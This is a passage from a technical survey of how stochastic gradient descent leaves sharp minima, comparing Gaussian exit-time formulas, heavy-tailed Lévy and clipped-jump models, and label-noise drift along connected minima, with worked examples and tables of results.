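Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, study the simpler question of how SGD moves within one valley. They assume that the gradient noise is Gaussian, that its covariance is constant near the minimum, that the SDE approximates SGD well, and that the loss is quadratic with positive curvature in every direction. The weights then follow an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process and settle into a Gaussian distribution around the minimum. Its covariance C satisfies

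HC + CH = ηΣ.

This is the previous section's equation for the spread around gradient flow, with the time derivative set to zero. Mandt and colleagues found that the predicted covariance closely matched the measured covariance in a linear regression on wine-quality data. A later section covers measured weight variances in neural networks.

The model has only one minimum, so it cannot describe which minimum SGD reaches, but it shows why the shape of the noise matters. Along an eigenvector of the Hessian with curvature h, isotropic noise gives the weights a variance of ησ²/(2h). The weights therefore fluctuate less in sharp directions, and each direction adds ησ²/4 to the average loss, whatever its curvature.

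Now suppose instead that Σ = H/b. The variance is then η/(2b) in every direction, and a direction of curvature h adds ηh/(4b) to the average loss. Summing over all directions gives the relation that Jastrzębski and colleagues derive:

average loss above the minimum = (η/(4b)) Tr H,

where the trace Tr H is the sum of the curvatures. With such noise, SGD stays higher on the walls of a sharp valley than on those of a flat one. The learning rate, the batch size and the gradient covariance are the "three factors" of their title. *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?* (2020) treats their relation as a special case of a more general one with four factors, which Wang derived in 2019.

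### Why the noise covariance resembles the Hessian

The assumption Σ = H/b comes from classical statistics. Classification networks usually output a probability for each label, and the loss on an example is ℓ = −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label. Differentiating twice gives

∇²ℓ = ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ − (∇²p)/p,

where ∇² stands for the matrix of second derivatives. The average of the left side over the training examples is the Hessian H. The average of ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ is the covariance S of single-example gradients plus ∇L∇Lᵀ, which is negligible near a minimum. What remains is the average of (∇²p)/p. If the labels are distributed as the network's probabilities predict, its expected value for each input is the sum of ∇²p over all possible labels. Probabilities sum to 1, so the second derivatives of their sum are zero. Hence S ≈ H and Σ ≈ H/b.

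Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use this argument for weights close to the true parameters of the model that generated the data. For a network with one hidden layer and a fixed output layer, they also prove a weaker result, a lower bound on the noise strength in the sharpest direction near a minimum. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, compared the two matrices entry by entry in a trained three-layer network on MNIST and found a correlation of up to 0.999. On a second data set, the covariance was 1.004 times H/b.

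The argument fails when the network memorises its training labels, because the labels no longer look like draws from its predictions. Suppose a network trained on a two-class problem gives every correct label a probability of 0.99. If those probabilities were accurate, one label in a hundred would be wrong, and these errors would contribute most of the gradient covariance. The training set contains no such errors, so S is only about 1% of H, provided the curvature of the network's output is small enough to ignore.

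With squared loss, the approximation fails at a perfect fit, where the noise is zero but the Hessian usually is not. So the noise may be strongest in the sharp directions and still be far weaker than H/b.

### How the direction of the noise affects escape

To measure how fast noise pushes SGD uphill, Zhu and colleagues start the SDE at a minimum and follow the average loss. Itô's formula, the chain rule for such equations, gives

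d E[L]/dt = −E|∇L|² + (η/2) E Tr(HΣ).

The gradient is zero at the minimum, so the average loss initially rises at the rate (η/2) Tr(HΣ). For a fixed total noise variance Tr Σ, this rate is highest when all the noise points in the sharpest direction. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, with curvature 100 in one direction and zero in the others, and the total noise variance is 1. Isotropic noise gives Tr(HΣ) = 0.1, while noise concentrated in the sharp direction gives 100.

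The rate describes only the initial rise in loss. By Markov's inequality, the average rise gives an upper bound on the probability that the loss reaches a given level, but no lower bound, so a high rate does not guarantee escape.

Zhu and colleagues therefore tested different kinds of noise on a small convolutional network with 11,330 weights. They trained it on 1,000 correctly labelled Fashion-MNIST images and 200 with random labels. They first used gradient descent without noise to reach a sharp minimum with 100% training accuracy, then continued from there with either SGD at η = 0.07 and b = 20 or gradient descent plus artificial Gaussian noise.

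SGD moved to flatter regions with better test accuracy, as did gradient descent with noise along the top eigenvectors of either the Hessian or the SGD noise covariance. Isotropic noise left the network where it was, both at the same total variance as SGD's noise and at the strength tuned for the best result. Noise with the same variance as SGD's in each weight but no correlation between weights also failed to move the network to a flatter region. Larger experiments with VGG11 gave similar results.

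This is good evidence that the direction of the noise matters. The evidence for escape is weaker, because Zhu and colleagues inferred it from changes in sharpness and test accuracy. A network that drifted along a connected valley from a sharp part to a flat part would show the same changes without crossing a barrier.

### The exit-time formula

Kramers calculated in 1940 how long a particle under constant noise takes to leave a valley. Let ΔL be the height of the barrier, h₀ the curvature at the minimum, and h₁ the absolute value of the curvature at the pass. The mean exit time is the probability of being in the valley divided by the flow of probability over the pass. The first is proportional to 1/√h₀, and the second to √h₁ exp(−2ΔL/(ησ²)). With one weight, the full result is

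τ ≈ (2π/√(h₀h₁)) exp(2ΔL/(ησ²)).

Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo (2025) note in *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* that the escape-time formula was rigorously proved only in 2004. In this formula, the escape time depends exponentially on the barrier height but only through a square root on the curvature at the minimum. With isotropic noise and the same barrier height, SGD therefore takes only about three times as long to escape a valley that is ten times flatter.

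Xie and colleagues repeat the calculation with Σ = H/b. Along the direction of escape, the noise variance is h₀/b near the minimum and h₁/b near the pass. They apply the first value to a fraction s of the climb and the second to the rest, which gives

τ = (2π/h₁) exp[ (2bΔL/η) ( s/h₀ + (1 − s)/h₁ ) ].

Here h₀ and h₁ are the curvatures along the escape direction only, and the number s, between 0 and 1, depends on the path. The curvature at the minimum is now inside the exponent. In a network with many valleys, SGD should spend time in each valley in proportion to its exit time, which would make the preference for flat minima exponential.

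The derivation makes three assumptions. The loss must be close to its second-order Taylor approximation near both the minimum and the pass. The probability distribution inside the valley must have settled, even though probability leaks slowly over the pass (quasi-equilibrium). The noise must be weak compared with the barrier (low temperature). As a rule of thumb, Xie and colleagues require ΔL to be more than six times ηh₀/(2b).

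The formula also depends on the noise at the pass, where the statistical argument for Σ = H/b does not apply. The Hessian there has a negative eigenvalue in the escape direction, and a variance cannot be negative, so Xie and colleagues use the eigenvalue's absolute value.

This example uses η = 0.1, ΔL = 0.01, s = ½ and h₁ = 10. Dividing τ by η gives the number of SGD steps.

| Batch size | Curvature at the minimum | Exponent | Mean exit time in steps |
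|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2 | 46 |
| 100 | 1 | 11 | 380,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 3 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 | 110 | about 4 × 10⁴⁸ |

At b = 100, SGD stays in the flatter basin about 8,000 times longer than in the sharper one, although the two barriers are equally high. At b = 1,000 the ratio is far larger, but SGD cannot leave even the sharp basin within any practical training run. This would explain why Keskar and colleagues found that large-batch training ended at sharp minima.

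The first row, however, lies outside the theory's range. The barrier there is only twice ηh₀/(2b), and the theory requires a factor of at least six. A single step at this learning rate and curvature also takes the mean displacement to zero, whereas the SDE describes a gradual descent. The ratio of 8,000 therefore illustrates how sensitive the formula is to curvature, but it is not a reliable prediction.

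Xie and colleagues tested the formula on a ten-dimensional function with known minima and on small two-layer networks trained on four real data sets. They varied one quantity at a time, rescaling the weights to change the sharpness by a factor k, and repeated every escape 100 times. The logarithm of the mean exit time should be linear in each of b, 1/η and 1/k, and in each case the measurements lay close to a straight line.

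In the networks, though, a "valley" was a box extending 0.05 on either side of each weight's starting value, so the edge of the box was not necessarily a pass between two minima. A quadratic bowl with no pass would give the same straight lines. In such a bowl, the variance of the weights is η/(2b), and the time to reach a distance r from the centre grows roughly like exp(br²/η). Rescaling the weights replaces r² with r²/k. The network experiments therefore support the assumption about the noise more than the account of crossing barriers.

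### Noise that shrinks with the loss

If the noise vanishes at a perfect fit, an escape formula with Σ = H/b must be wrong there, because it predicts a positive escape rate when SGD cannot move at all. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, correct this for squared loss. The loss on example i is ℓᵢ = ½rᵢ², where rᵢ is the error of the network's output fᵢ. Its gradient is rᵢ∇fᵢ, so near a minimum

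S ≈ (1/n) ∑ᵢ rᵢ² ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ = (2/n) ∑ᵢ ℓᵢ ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ.

They then assume that the individual losses are uncorrelated with the matrices ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ, which allows them to average the two separately. The average of the matrices is approximately the Hessian H at the minimum, and the result is

Σ(w) ≈ 2L(w)H/b.

This agrees with H/b only when L = ½, which is the expected squared loss when the errors have variance 1, as the statistical argument assumes. A network that fits its data much better than that has noise much weaker than H/b.

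In this model the noise grows as SGD climbs. Mori and colleagues simplify the equation with a new clock that runs at a speed proportional to the current loss. Measured on this clock, the noise no longer depends on the loss, and the drift becomes −∇L/L, which is the negative gradient of log L. SGD then behaves like a process with constant noise on the landscape log L, and what matters for escape is the ratio of the loss at the pass to the loss at the minimum. If q is the number of directions in which the curvature at the minimum is not negligible, the escape rate is

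κ ≈ (√(h₀h₁)/(2π)) (L_pass/L_min)^−(b/(ηh₀) + 1 − q/2).

With one such direction, b = 100, η = 0.1 and h₀ = 10, the exponent is −100.5. A rise in loss from 0.50 to 0.51 slows escape by a factor of about 7, almost the same as the e² in the first row of the table. An equal rise from 0.01 to 0.02 slows it by a factor of about 10³⁰. So SGD can leave a poor fit fairly easily, but it becomes trapped as the loss approaches zero.

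Under this formula, SGD also favours minima with few sharp directions, because the exponent shrinks in magnitude as the number of sharp directions, q, grows. Mori and colleagues conclude that a minimum is stable only if q is less than 2(b/(ηh₀) + 1).

They confirmed that noise strength and loss were roughly proportional late in training, for a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. To test the escape rate, they trained a network with ten hidden units to tell even from odd digits, until the loss settled near 0.035. They then restarted SGD with b = 10 and various learning rates, and measured how long the loss took to exceed a chosen threshold, averaged over 100 runs. The times followed the predicted power law with q = 9 and h₀ set to the largest measured eigenvalue, 95.6. From the spectrum, they could tell only that q was around 10, so they chose the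 exact value to fit the data. This test also measures how long SGD takes to reach a certain loss, not whether it crosses into another valley.

Meng, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise*, consider a minimum where the individual gradients do not vanish. With one weight, the noise variance near such a minimum is about σ₀² + cx², where x is the displacement and c comes from differences in curvature between batches. They obtain the exit time

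τ = 2π/((1 − 1/(2κ))√(h₀h₁)) · (1 + 2ΔL/(κησ₀²))^(κ − ½),

where κ now stands for the ratio h₀/(ηc). As c goes to zero, κ goes to infinity and Kramers's exponential returns. Their version of the Fokker–Planck equation treats position-dependent noise slightly differently from the SDE for SGD, which would add about 1 to the power. In a simulation with two weights, their process left a sharp minimum about as often as SGD did, while constant noise of the same strength at the minimum did so less often.

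Meng and colleagues describe their exit time as polynomial in the barrier height, whereas under constant noise it is exponential. The difference can be small in practice, because the polynomial's exponent grows in proportion to b/η and is about 100 in the example for Mori's formula.

### Missing noise and high barriers

A more basic objection to the Gibbs density as the stationary distribution is that it assumes equal noise in all directions. The deviations of the n individual gradients from their average sum to zero, so they span at most n − 1 directions. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, SGD at any given point has no noise in at least 950,001 directions.

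Barbieri and colleagues give a simple example in which the loss is a quadratic bowl and the noise acts only on the first weight. That weight settles into a Gaussian distribution, while all the others converge to the minimum. The stationary distribution lies on a line, so it has no density over the full space of weights, and no Gibbs-type formula can describe it. In a quadratic bowl with constant noise, the stationary distribution lacks a density whenever an eigenvector of the Hessian points in a noiseless direction. Otherwise, the gradient spreads the noise into the remaining directions.

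For more general losses, Barbieri and colleagues prove that at least one stationary distribution exists, provided the noise is bounded and varies smoothly and the loss pulls strongly enough towards the centre from far away. They do not prove that there is only one. If SGD can fit the data perfectly, there are usually many stationary distributions, because a run that reaches a perfect fit never leaves it. Which fit SGD reaches then depends on where it started and what path it took, not on the long-run balance between basins.

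Escape formulas do not require SGD to reach a global equilibrium, but they apply only if training runs long enough for escapes to happen. Mandt and colleagues observed that exit times are typically exponential in the height of the barrier, which can make a local minimum very stable despite the noise. The known bounds are loose for the true, degenerate noise of SGD. Barbieri and colleagues prove a lower bound on the exit time that grows linearly with b/η, and an upper bound that grows exponentially with b/η and requires some noise in at least one direction.

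The exponential dependence on barrier height also limits where the theory of Xie and colleagues is useful in practice. In the earlier example of a sharp basin, with b = 100, η = 0.1 and both curvatures equal to 10, the low-temperature rule requires a barrier of at least 0.03, at which the mean exit takes about 2,500 steps. At a barrier of 0.05 it takes about 140,000 steps, or 280 passes through CIFAR-10, and at 0.1 it takes 3 billion. The formula therefore meets its own assumptions and predicts exits fast enough to matter in an ordinary training run only for barriers between roughly 0.03 and 0.05. If SGD regularly leaves sharp basins behind higher barriers, it must do so by some means other than Gaussian noise, such as rare jumps large enough to clear the basin in one step.

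## The Lévy view: rare large jumps carry SGD out of narrow basins

Şimşekli and colleagues base the Lévy view on the fact that a Lévy path can jump out of a basin, while a Brownian path has to climb out. The time to climb out is exponential in the barrier height, so even a slightly higher barrier outweighs a much greater width. They argue that a Brownian process therefore stays longest in deep basins, which doesn't explain the observation that SGD ends up in wide ones.

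### Exit times under Lévy noise

With one weight and a single number ε for the size of the noise, the Lévy equation is

dX = −∇L(X) dt + ε dL^α.

For SGD, the earlier derivation gives ε = η^((α−1)/α) σ.

Şimşekli and colleagues use a 2007 theorem by Pavlyukevich. It applies to a loss with several minima separated by hilltops, with nonzero curvature at each of these points and a gradient that grows faster than linearly far from the origin. In the limit of small ε, the time the process takes to move from one minimum to another is exponentially distributed, with a mean proportional to ε^(−α). The constant of proportionality depends on α and on the positions of the minima and hilltops, but not on the height of the barrier. For Brownian motion with the same ε, the mean time contains Kramers's exponential factor exp(2ΔL/ε²), where ΔL is the barrier height.

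At ε = 0.1, α = 1.5 and ΔL = 0.05, ignoring constant prefactors, the Lévy escape time is about 32 and the Brownian escape time is about 22,000. Doubling the barrier raises the Brownian time to about 485 million and leaves the Lévy time at 32. But with a barrier of 0.01, the Brownian time is about 7, so jumping is faster only if the barrier is high enough.

Imkeller and Pavlyukevich, in *Metastable Behaviour of Small Noise Lévy-Driven Diffusions*, prove the theorem for a wider class of Lévy processes, and their proof shows why the height does not appear in the result. They separate small jumps from large ones with a cutoff chosen so that the small jumps, once multiplied by ε, vanish as ε goes to zero. Between two large jumps, the small ones have an exponentially small chance of moving the process noticeably. If a large jump does not leave the basin, the process follows gradient flow back to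 the minimum and arrives long before the next large jump. The process therefore almost always exits in a single jump that starts near the minimum and is longer than the distance to the edge.

The mean exit time follows from counting such jumps. In their normalisation, Lévy motion makes jumps longer than u at an average rate of 2/(αu^α). Let a be the distance from the minimum to the edge, equal on both sides. After multiplication by ε, jumps longer than a occur at a rate of (2/α)(ε/a)^α, and the mean waiting time is the reciprocal:

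τ ≈ (α/2)(a/ε)^α.

*On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (Şimşekli, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues, 2019) uses this formula to argue that SGD stays longer in wide basins. For α = 1.5, SGD takes about 32 times as long to leave a basin that is ten times as wide.

One SGD step takes η units of time, so the formula gives an exit after about (α/2)(a/(ησ))^α steps. Since σ is proportional to b^(1/α − 1), the number of steps is proportional to b^(α−1)/η^α. For α = 1.5, increasing b from 256 to 5,000 multiplies the number of steps by about 4.4 and the number of passes through the data by about 86. Large-batch training would therefore leave narrow basins far less often in a fixed number of passes. The direction of this effect agrees with the results of Keskar and colleagues, although the dependence on batch size is much weaker than in the exponential formulas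 of the Gaussian view.

These results can hold even when the jumps have finite variance. Imkeller and Pavlyukevich assume only that the frequency of large jumps falls off as a power of their length, and this power can be high enough to make the variance finite. Jumps with much lighter tails need a separate analysis, which *First exit times for Lévy-driven diffusions with exponentially light jumps* (2007) provides.

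### Two wells of different width

With several basins, the same counting gives the rate of each transition. Let sⱼ₋₁ and sⱼ be the edges of basin j. If time is measured in units of ε^(−α), the process jumps from minimum mᵢ into basin j at the rate

qᵢⱼ = (1/α) | |sⱼ₋₁ − mᵢ|^(−α) − |sⱼ − mᵢ|^(−α) |.

This is the rate of jumps that reach the near edge of basin j, minus the rate of jumps that overshoot its far edge. In the limit of small ε, the process behaves like a Markov chain that hops between the minima at these rates.

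Suppose there are two minima, at −1 and 3, with a barrier at 0, and each basin's only edge is at the barrier. The process leaves the minimum at −1 at the rate 1/α and the minimum at 3 at the rate 3^(−α)/α. In the long run it must make as many hops in one direction as in the other, so it spends 3^α times as long in the wider basin as in the narrower one. At α = 1.2 this factor is about 3.7, so the process spends 79% of its time in the wider basin.

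These odds do not depend on the depths of the two wells, whereas under Brownian noise they depend mainly on depth. If both minima have the same curvature and the narrow well is deeper by 0.05, then under the Gibbs density at ε = 0.1 the process is in the narrow well about 22,000 times as often as in the wide one. Imkeller and Pavlyukevich describe the same contrast in the limit of small noise. On the time scale of an exit from the shallower well, a Brownian process moves to the deeper well and stays there, while the Lévy process keeps moving between the two.

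Heavier tails (smaller α) speed up the exits but weaken the preference for the wider basin. SGD jumps into the wide basin more often, as Şimşekli and colleagues write, but it also jumps back out more often, and the long-run odds in this example fall from 5.2 at α = 1.5 to 3.7 at α = 1.2. In this model the odds do not depend on the learning rate η or the batch size b. These change how quickly SGD approaches the long-run odds, so they affect the choice of basin only when training is too short to reach those odds.

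### Basin width instead of curvature

Under Lévy noise, the exit time depends on the distance a from the minimum to the edge, not on the curvature at the bottom, as long as that curvature is positive. Of the two basins compared earlier, the process therefore stays longer in the broad bowl with a thin groove at the bottom, although its minimum is sharper than that of the trench with a level floor and steep walls close together. At equal barrier heights, the formula of Xie and colleagues gives a longer stay in the trench.

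This makes it harder to explain the large-batch experiments with the Lévy view. Keskar and colleagues measured how steeply the loss rises in a small box around the solution, which gives little information about the distance to the edge of the basin. To conclude from the Lévy view that SGD favours flat minima, one has to assume that wide basins usually have flat minima.

With many weights, the direction of the jumps also matters. Şimşekli and colleagues' equation gives every weight its own independent Lévy motion, and such motions almost surely never jump at the same moment. Each large jump therefore changes a single weight, and the exit time depends on the basin's width only along the weight axes. In a real network, however, a large gradient usually changes many weights at once.

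The theorem also requires isolated minima, whereas an over-parameterised network has a connected surface of them. Şimşekli and colleagues list the case of minima with directions of zero curvature as an open problem. They are also unsure whether the jumps in real training runs lead to new basins. In one fully connected network, accuracy dropped abruptly after about 1,000 steps, when their estimate of α was lowest, and then recovered. They could not tell whether SGD had landed in another basin or in a better part of the same one.

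### Exit times of discrete SGD

The theorem describes a continuous-time process, but SGD takes discrete steps. In *First Exit Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent Under Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise*, Nguyen, Şimşekli and colleagues (2019) study how small the learning rate η must be for SGD's exit times to be close to those of the continuous process. They compare the SDE with its Euler discretisation and bound the probability that the discrete process has stayed within a distance a of the minimum for K steps. The lower bound is the SDE's probability of staying within a slightly smaller radius over the same time, and the upper bound is its probability for a slightly larger radius, up to error terms that can be made small by lowering η.

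The permitted learning rate falls as the number of weights grows, as the time horizon lengthens and as the noise gets weaker. These requirements are severe because weaker noise also lengthens exit times. For example, if ε = 0.1, α = 1.5, the horizon is 32, the tolerance for one of the error terms is 0.1, the gradient's smoothness exponent is 0.7 and the remaining constants are 1, the condition allows a learning rate of about 10⁻⁸. The condition is only sufficient, so the exit times may still agree at larger learning rates, but the theorem does not guarantee agreement at the learning rates people use. In SGD itself, ε also shrinks with the learning rate η, so lowering η lengthens the exit time that the approximation has to cover.

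Their proof also needs some Brownian noise in addition to the Lévy noise. It measures how far apart the probability distributions of the two paths are, using a change of measure that is unavailable for this equation without a Brownian term.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the result on a quadratic bowl, using simulations at η = 10⁻¹⁰ as the reference. The error in the mean exit time grew with η. They then trained fully connected networks on MNIST to at least 90% accuracy and measured how long SGD, with b = 10 and no added noise, took to move a distance of 1 from its starting point. The error again grew with the learning rate, and faster for wider and deeper networks. Such discretisation errors also occur with Brownian noise, so the experiment supports the need for small steps in large networks more than the Lévy model.

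### Clipped jumps

Many training programs clip the gradient, shortening it whenever it exceeds a set length. Wang, Oh and Rhee (2021), in *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-Tailed Noise*, show that clipping substantially changes the effect of heavy-tailed noise. In their model, no step can be longer than a threshold c. They analyse the discrete steps directly, without an SDE. The noise is independent from step to step, and the chance that it exceeds x falls off roughly like x^(−α), where α can be any number above 1.

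If the edge of the basin is a distance a from the minimum, SGD needs at least J large jumps to leave, where J is a/c rounded up. They prove that the exit takes on the order of

(1/η)^(1 + (α−1)J) steps.

The exponent comes from the time available between jumps. To move SGD a fixed distance in one step, the noise must be of size 1/η, which has a probability of about η^α. After such a jump, the gradient brings SGD back to the minimum in about 1/η steps. The next large jump must come within that time, which has a probability of about (1/η) · η^α = η^(α−1). An exit by J jumps therefore has a probability per step of about η^α · η^((α−1)(J−1)), the reciprocal of the expression above. Without clipping, J is 1 and the exit takes about (1/η)^α steps, as in the Lévy equation.

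Clipping hardly changes the time SGD needs to leave a narrow basin, because one clipped jump is still enough to escape. Leaving a wide basin now takes several jumps in quick succession. As η goes to zero, the time SGD stays in the basins that need the most jumps grows without bound relative to its stay in the others. Wang and colleagues prove that the share of time SGD spends outside these widest basins goes to zero, provided the run is long enough. Without clipping, SGD still spends a fixed share of its time in narrow basins, such as the 21% in the two-well example.

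At a given learning rate, the effect can be modest. For α = 1.2 and η = 0.001, the exponents for one, two and three jumps are 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, so each additional jump lengthens the stay only about fourfold, apart from constants. Those constants can be large. Wang and colleagues, for example, simulated a loss with four minima and multiplied the noise by 0.1, which makes every large jump about 16 times rarer. With a clipping threshold of c = 0.5, the two narrow basins took one jump to escape and the other two took two jumps. Clipped SGD spent almost no time in the narrow basins, whereas unclipped SGD kept visiting all four. With Gaussian noise, SGD stayed in the narrow basin where it started. In separate runs with different thresholds, the mean exit times followed the predicted powers of η.

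If the threshold c is larger than the width of every basin, one jump is enough to leave any of them, and SGD no longer eliminates the narrower ones. The theorem also requires every minimum to be reachable from every other by typical moves, which are those that take no more than the fewest jumps needed to leave the current basin. Suppose the middle of three basins has its left edge 0.6 from the minimum and its right edge 0.9 away. At c = 0.5, two jumps can cross either edge, but at c = 0.4 they cover at most 0.8, so SGD almost always leaves to the left. The condition can then fail, in which case the theorem holds only within groups of minima that are reachable from one another by typical moves.

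*Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape* (Wang and Rhee, 2025) extends the result to many weights and to noise that varies with position. Wang and Rhee define the width of a basin as the smallest number of clipped jumps that can carry SGD out of it, with gradient flow acting between the jumps. As η goes to zero, the fraction of time SGD spends close to the minima of the widest basins approaches 1.

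This theorem makes two assumptions that ordinary training does not meet. First, it assumes that the noise acts in every direction at every point, but SGD's gradient noise spans at most n − 1 directions and vanishes at a perfect fit. Second, it assumes that the longest possible step c stays fixed as η shrinks. If a program clips the gradient before multiplying it by η, the longest step shrinks with η. The same holds for unclipped SGD on a finite data set, because its noise is bounded. An exit then takes more jumps as η falls, and the power law no longer applies.

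### Training with added heavy-tailed noise

Wang and colleagues found no heavy tails in the gradient noise of their image-classification networks at random initialisation, so they added them. At each step, they took the difference between a small-batch gradient and a large-batch gradient as a sample of the noise. They multiplied it by a heavy-tailed random number, added it to a small-batch gradient and clipped the resulting step. The large jumps therefore came from the random multiplier, not SGD's own sampling. A later section covers measurements of the tails of unmodified gradient noise.

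Wang and Rhee repeated the experiments with a tail index of 1.4 for the random factor, small batches of 100 examples and five runs per setting. They used 1,200 images from Fashion-MNIST (200 of them with random labels), 25,000 from SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and all of CIFAR-10. They measured sharpness as the average change in training loss after adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight.

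| Training method | Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy, SVHN | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Sharpness, Fashion-MNIST | Sharpness, SVHN | Sharpness, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large batch | 68.8% | 82.9% | 69.8% | 0.028 | 0.614 | 1.948 |
| Small batch | 68.9% | 85.9% | 74.5% | 0.008 | 0.041 | 0.039 |
| Small batch with clipping | 68.4% | 86.0% | 74.2% | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.055 |
| Added noise, no clipping | 52.5% | 30.5% | 40.1% | 0.084 | 2.451 | 3.708 |
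| Added noise and clipping, separate batches | 69.6% | 88.3% | 76.2% | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| Added noise and clipping, same batch | 70.0% | 88.2% | 75.5% | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.060 |

The two versions with noise and clipping differ in whether the gradient and the noise sample come from the same small batch. Both improved test accuracy on all three data sets, though on Fashion-MNIST the gain was only about one percentage point. Clipping alone made little difference, as one would expect if SGD's own noise rarely produces a very long step.

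The runs with added noise but no clipping did badly because they were unstable. The results were still poor after Wang and Rhee lowered the learning rate, trained for longer and capped the size of the weights. This shows that the method needs clipping to train at all, but it does not test whether unclipped jumps lead to wide basins.

The link to flatness is also incomplete. On CIFAR-10, the same-batch version was more accurate than plain small-batch training but had higher average sharpness. The sharpness measure describes the loss near the solution, while the theorem concerns the distance to the edge of the basin. The runs with noise and clipping ended with 5,000 large-batch steps without added noise, to let the weights settle, so they differed from plain small-batch training in more than the jumps.

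The gains persisted with stronger training methods. Wang and colleagues used randomly altered training images and a falling learning rate. Compared with clipped small-batch SGD, they raised the accuracy of a VGG11 network on CIFAR-10 from 89.5% to 90.7%, and that of the larger VGG16 on CIFAR-100 from 56.3% to 65.4%. Wang and Rhee added a clipped heavy-tailed step after every step of Adam and gained between one and three percentage points on wide residual networks, a newer type of image-recognition network. But this version multiplied a whole small-batch gradient by the random factor, instead of the noise alone. Because the factor is positive, each iteration also included an extra and often longer step downhill, so a comparison with Adam alone cannot separate the effect of that step from the effect of the heavy-tailed noise.

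In *Adaptive Heavy-Tailed Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Gong, Batista and Lafaye de Micheaux (2025) add stable noise directly to the weights and change its tail index during training. The index starts at 1 and moves towards 2, either on a fixed schedule or as an estimate of the sharpness rises, so the largest jumps come early. The size of the noise also decreases over time. In tests on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, averaged over 15 random seeds, they report test accuracy 5–20% higher than plain SGD in the first few epochs.

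Their theoretical justification uses an escape time that is exponential in the barrier height even for heavy-tailed noise, which conflicts with Pavlyukevich's theorem. The algorithm also makes the tails lighter as sharpness rises, although they describe it as adding heavier tails in sharp regions. One of their main results is that the method can train networks from all-zero weights, where plain SGD fails. From such a start, all units in a hidden layer receive the same gradient, and any random noise, including Gaussian noise, would make them differ.

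## The drift view: noise moves SGD along a connected set of minima

In the Gaussian and Lévy views, SGD reaches a different solution by moving from one valley of the loss to another. But an over-parameterised network has a connected surface of minima, and SGD can move along it from a sharp solution to a flat one without crossing a barrier. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, study this movement at small learning rates η, where drifting along the surface takes about 1/η² steps, while crossing a barrier would take a number of steps exponential in 1/η.

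SGD can drift along the surface of minima because the noise pushes the weights off it, to places where the gradient is not zero. If the weights stayed on the surface, SGD would at most wander at random, since the gradient there is zero and the noise averages to zero.

### How fluctuations across a valley cause a drift along it

Suppose the minima form a curve, like the bottom of a gutter. Let s be the position along the gutter and z the distance from its bottom line, so that near the minima

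L ≈ ½h(s)z²,

where h(s) is the curvature across the gutter. The slope of the loss along the gutter is ½h′(s)z². Because z is squared, the slope has the same sign on both sides of the bottom line, and a step against it always leads towards smaller h, where the gutter is flatter.

The strength of this push depends on how far the noise spreads the weights. Let the noise across the gutter have variance Σ, a single number here. In that direction SGD behaves like the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process of the earlier sections, and after about 1/(ηh) steps z has a variance of V = ηΣ/(2h). The average movement along the gutter in one step is therefore

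−η · ½h′(s)V = −η²Σh′(s)/(4h(s)).

Each step adds a shift of size η², so after about 1/η² steps the weights have travelled a distance that does not shrink as η shrinks. Any noise along the set of minima acts on the same time scale, because each step adds a variance of size η² to the position.

Most theoretical work on this effect uses label noise. At every step, the training program adds a fresh random error with mean zero and variance δ² to the target of each example in the batch. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes this as a particularly tractable case of noise that depends on the weights. For squared loss, the formula of Mori and colleagues, Σ ≈ 2LH/b, becomes exact at a perfect fit to the original targets, because the random errors are independent of the network's gradients. These errors give an average loss of ½δ², hence

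Σ = δ²H/b

at every point of the surface.

In the gutter, this gives V = ηδ²/(2b) at every position, and the push equals a gradient step on (ηδ²/(4b))h(s), which is also the average loss due to the fluctuations, ½hV. With many weights, the trace of the Hessian replaces h, and SGD slowly lowers (ηδ²/(4b)) Tr H as it moves along the surface.

The drift does not always reduce the average loss. If the noise has the same variance σ² everywhere, fluctuations across the gutter add ησ²/4 to the loss at every position, so moving along the gutter does not change the average loss. The formula still predicts a drift, which lowers log h.

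### Two weights and one noisy label

The two-weight network from the first section has the loss ½(uv − 1)² and a curve of minima at uv = 1, where the trace of the Hessian is u² + v². The trace is about 16 at (4, ¼) and reaches its minimum on the curve, 2, at (1, 1). With label noise and b = 1, SGD drifts along the curve in the direction that lowers (ηδ²/4)(u² + v²), so it should move from (4, ¼) towards (1, 1).

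An exact formula from Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations*, confirms this and gives the speed. Let g be the derivative of the batch loss with respect to the output uv. One SGD step changes u by −ηgv and v by −ηgu. Squaring the new weights and subtracting gives

u² − v² after the step = (1 − η²g²)(u² − v²) before the step.

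On the curve, g is the label error up to sign, so g² averages δ² and the imbalance u² − v² shrinks roughly like exp(−η²δ²k) over k steps. Together with uv = 1, this determines both weights. For η = 0.01 and δ = 1, the drift is as follows:

| Steps | u | v | Trace of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 16.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.41 | 6.2 |
| 20,000 | 1.60 | 0.63 | 2.9 |
| 30,000 | 1.21 | 0.82 | 2.2 |
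| 50,000 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 2.0 |

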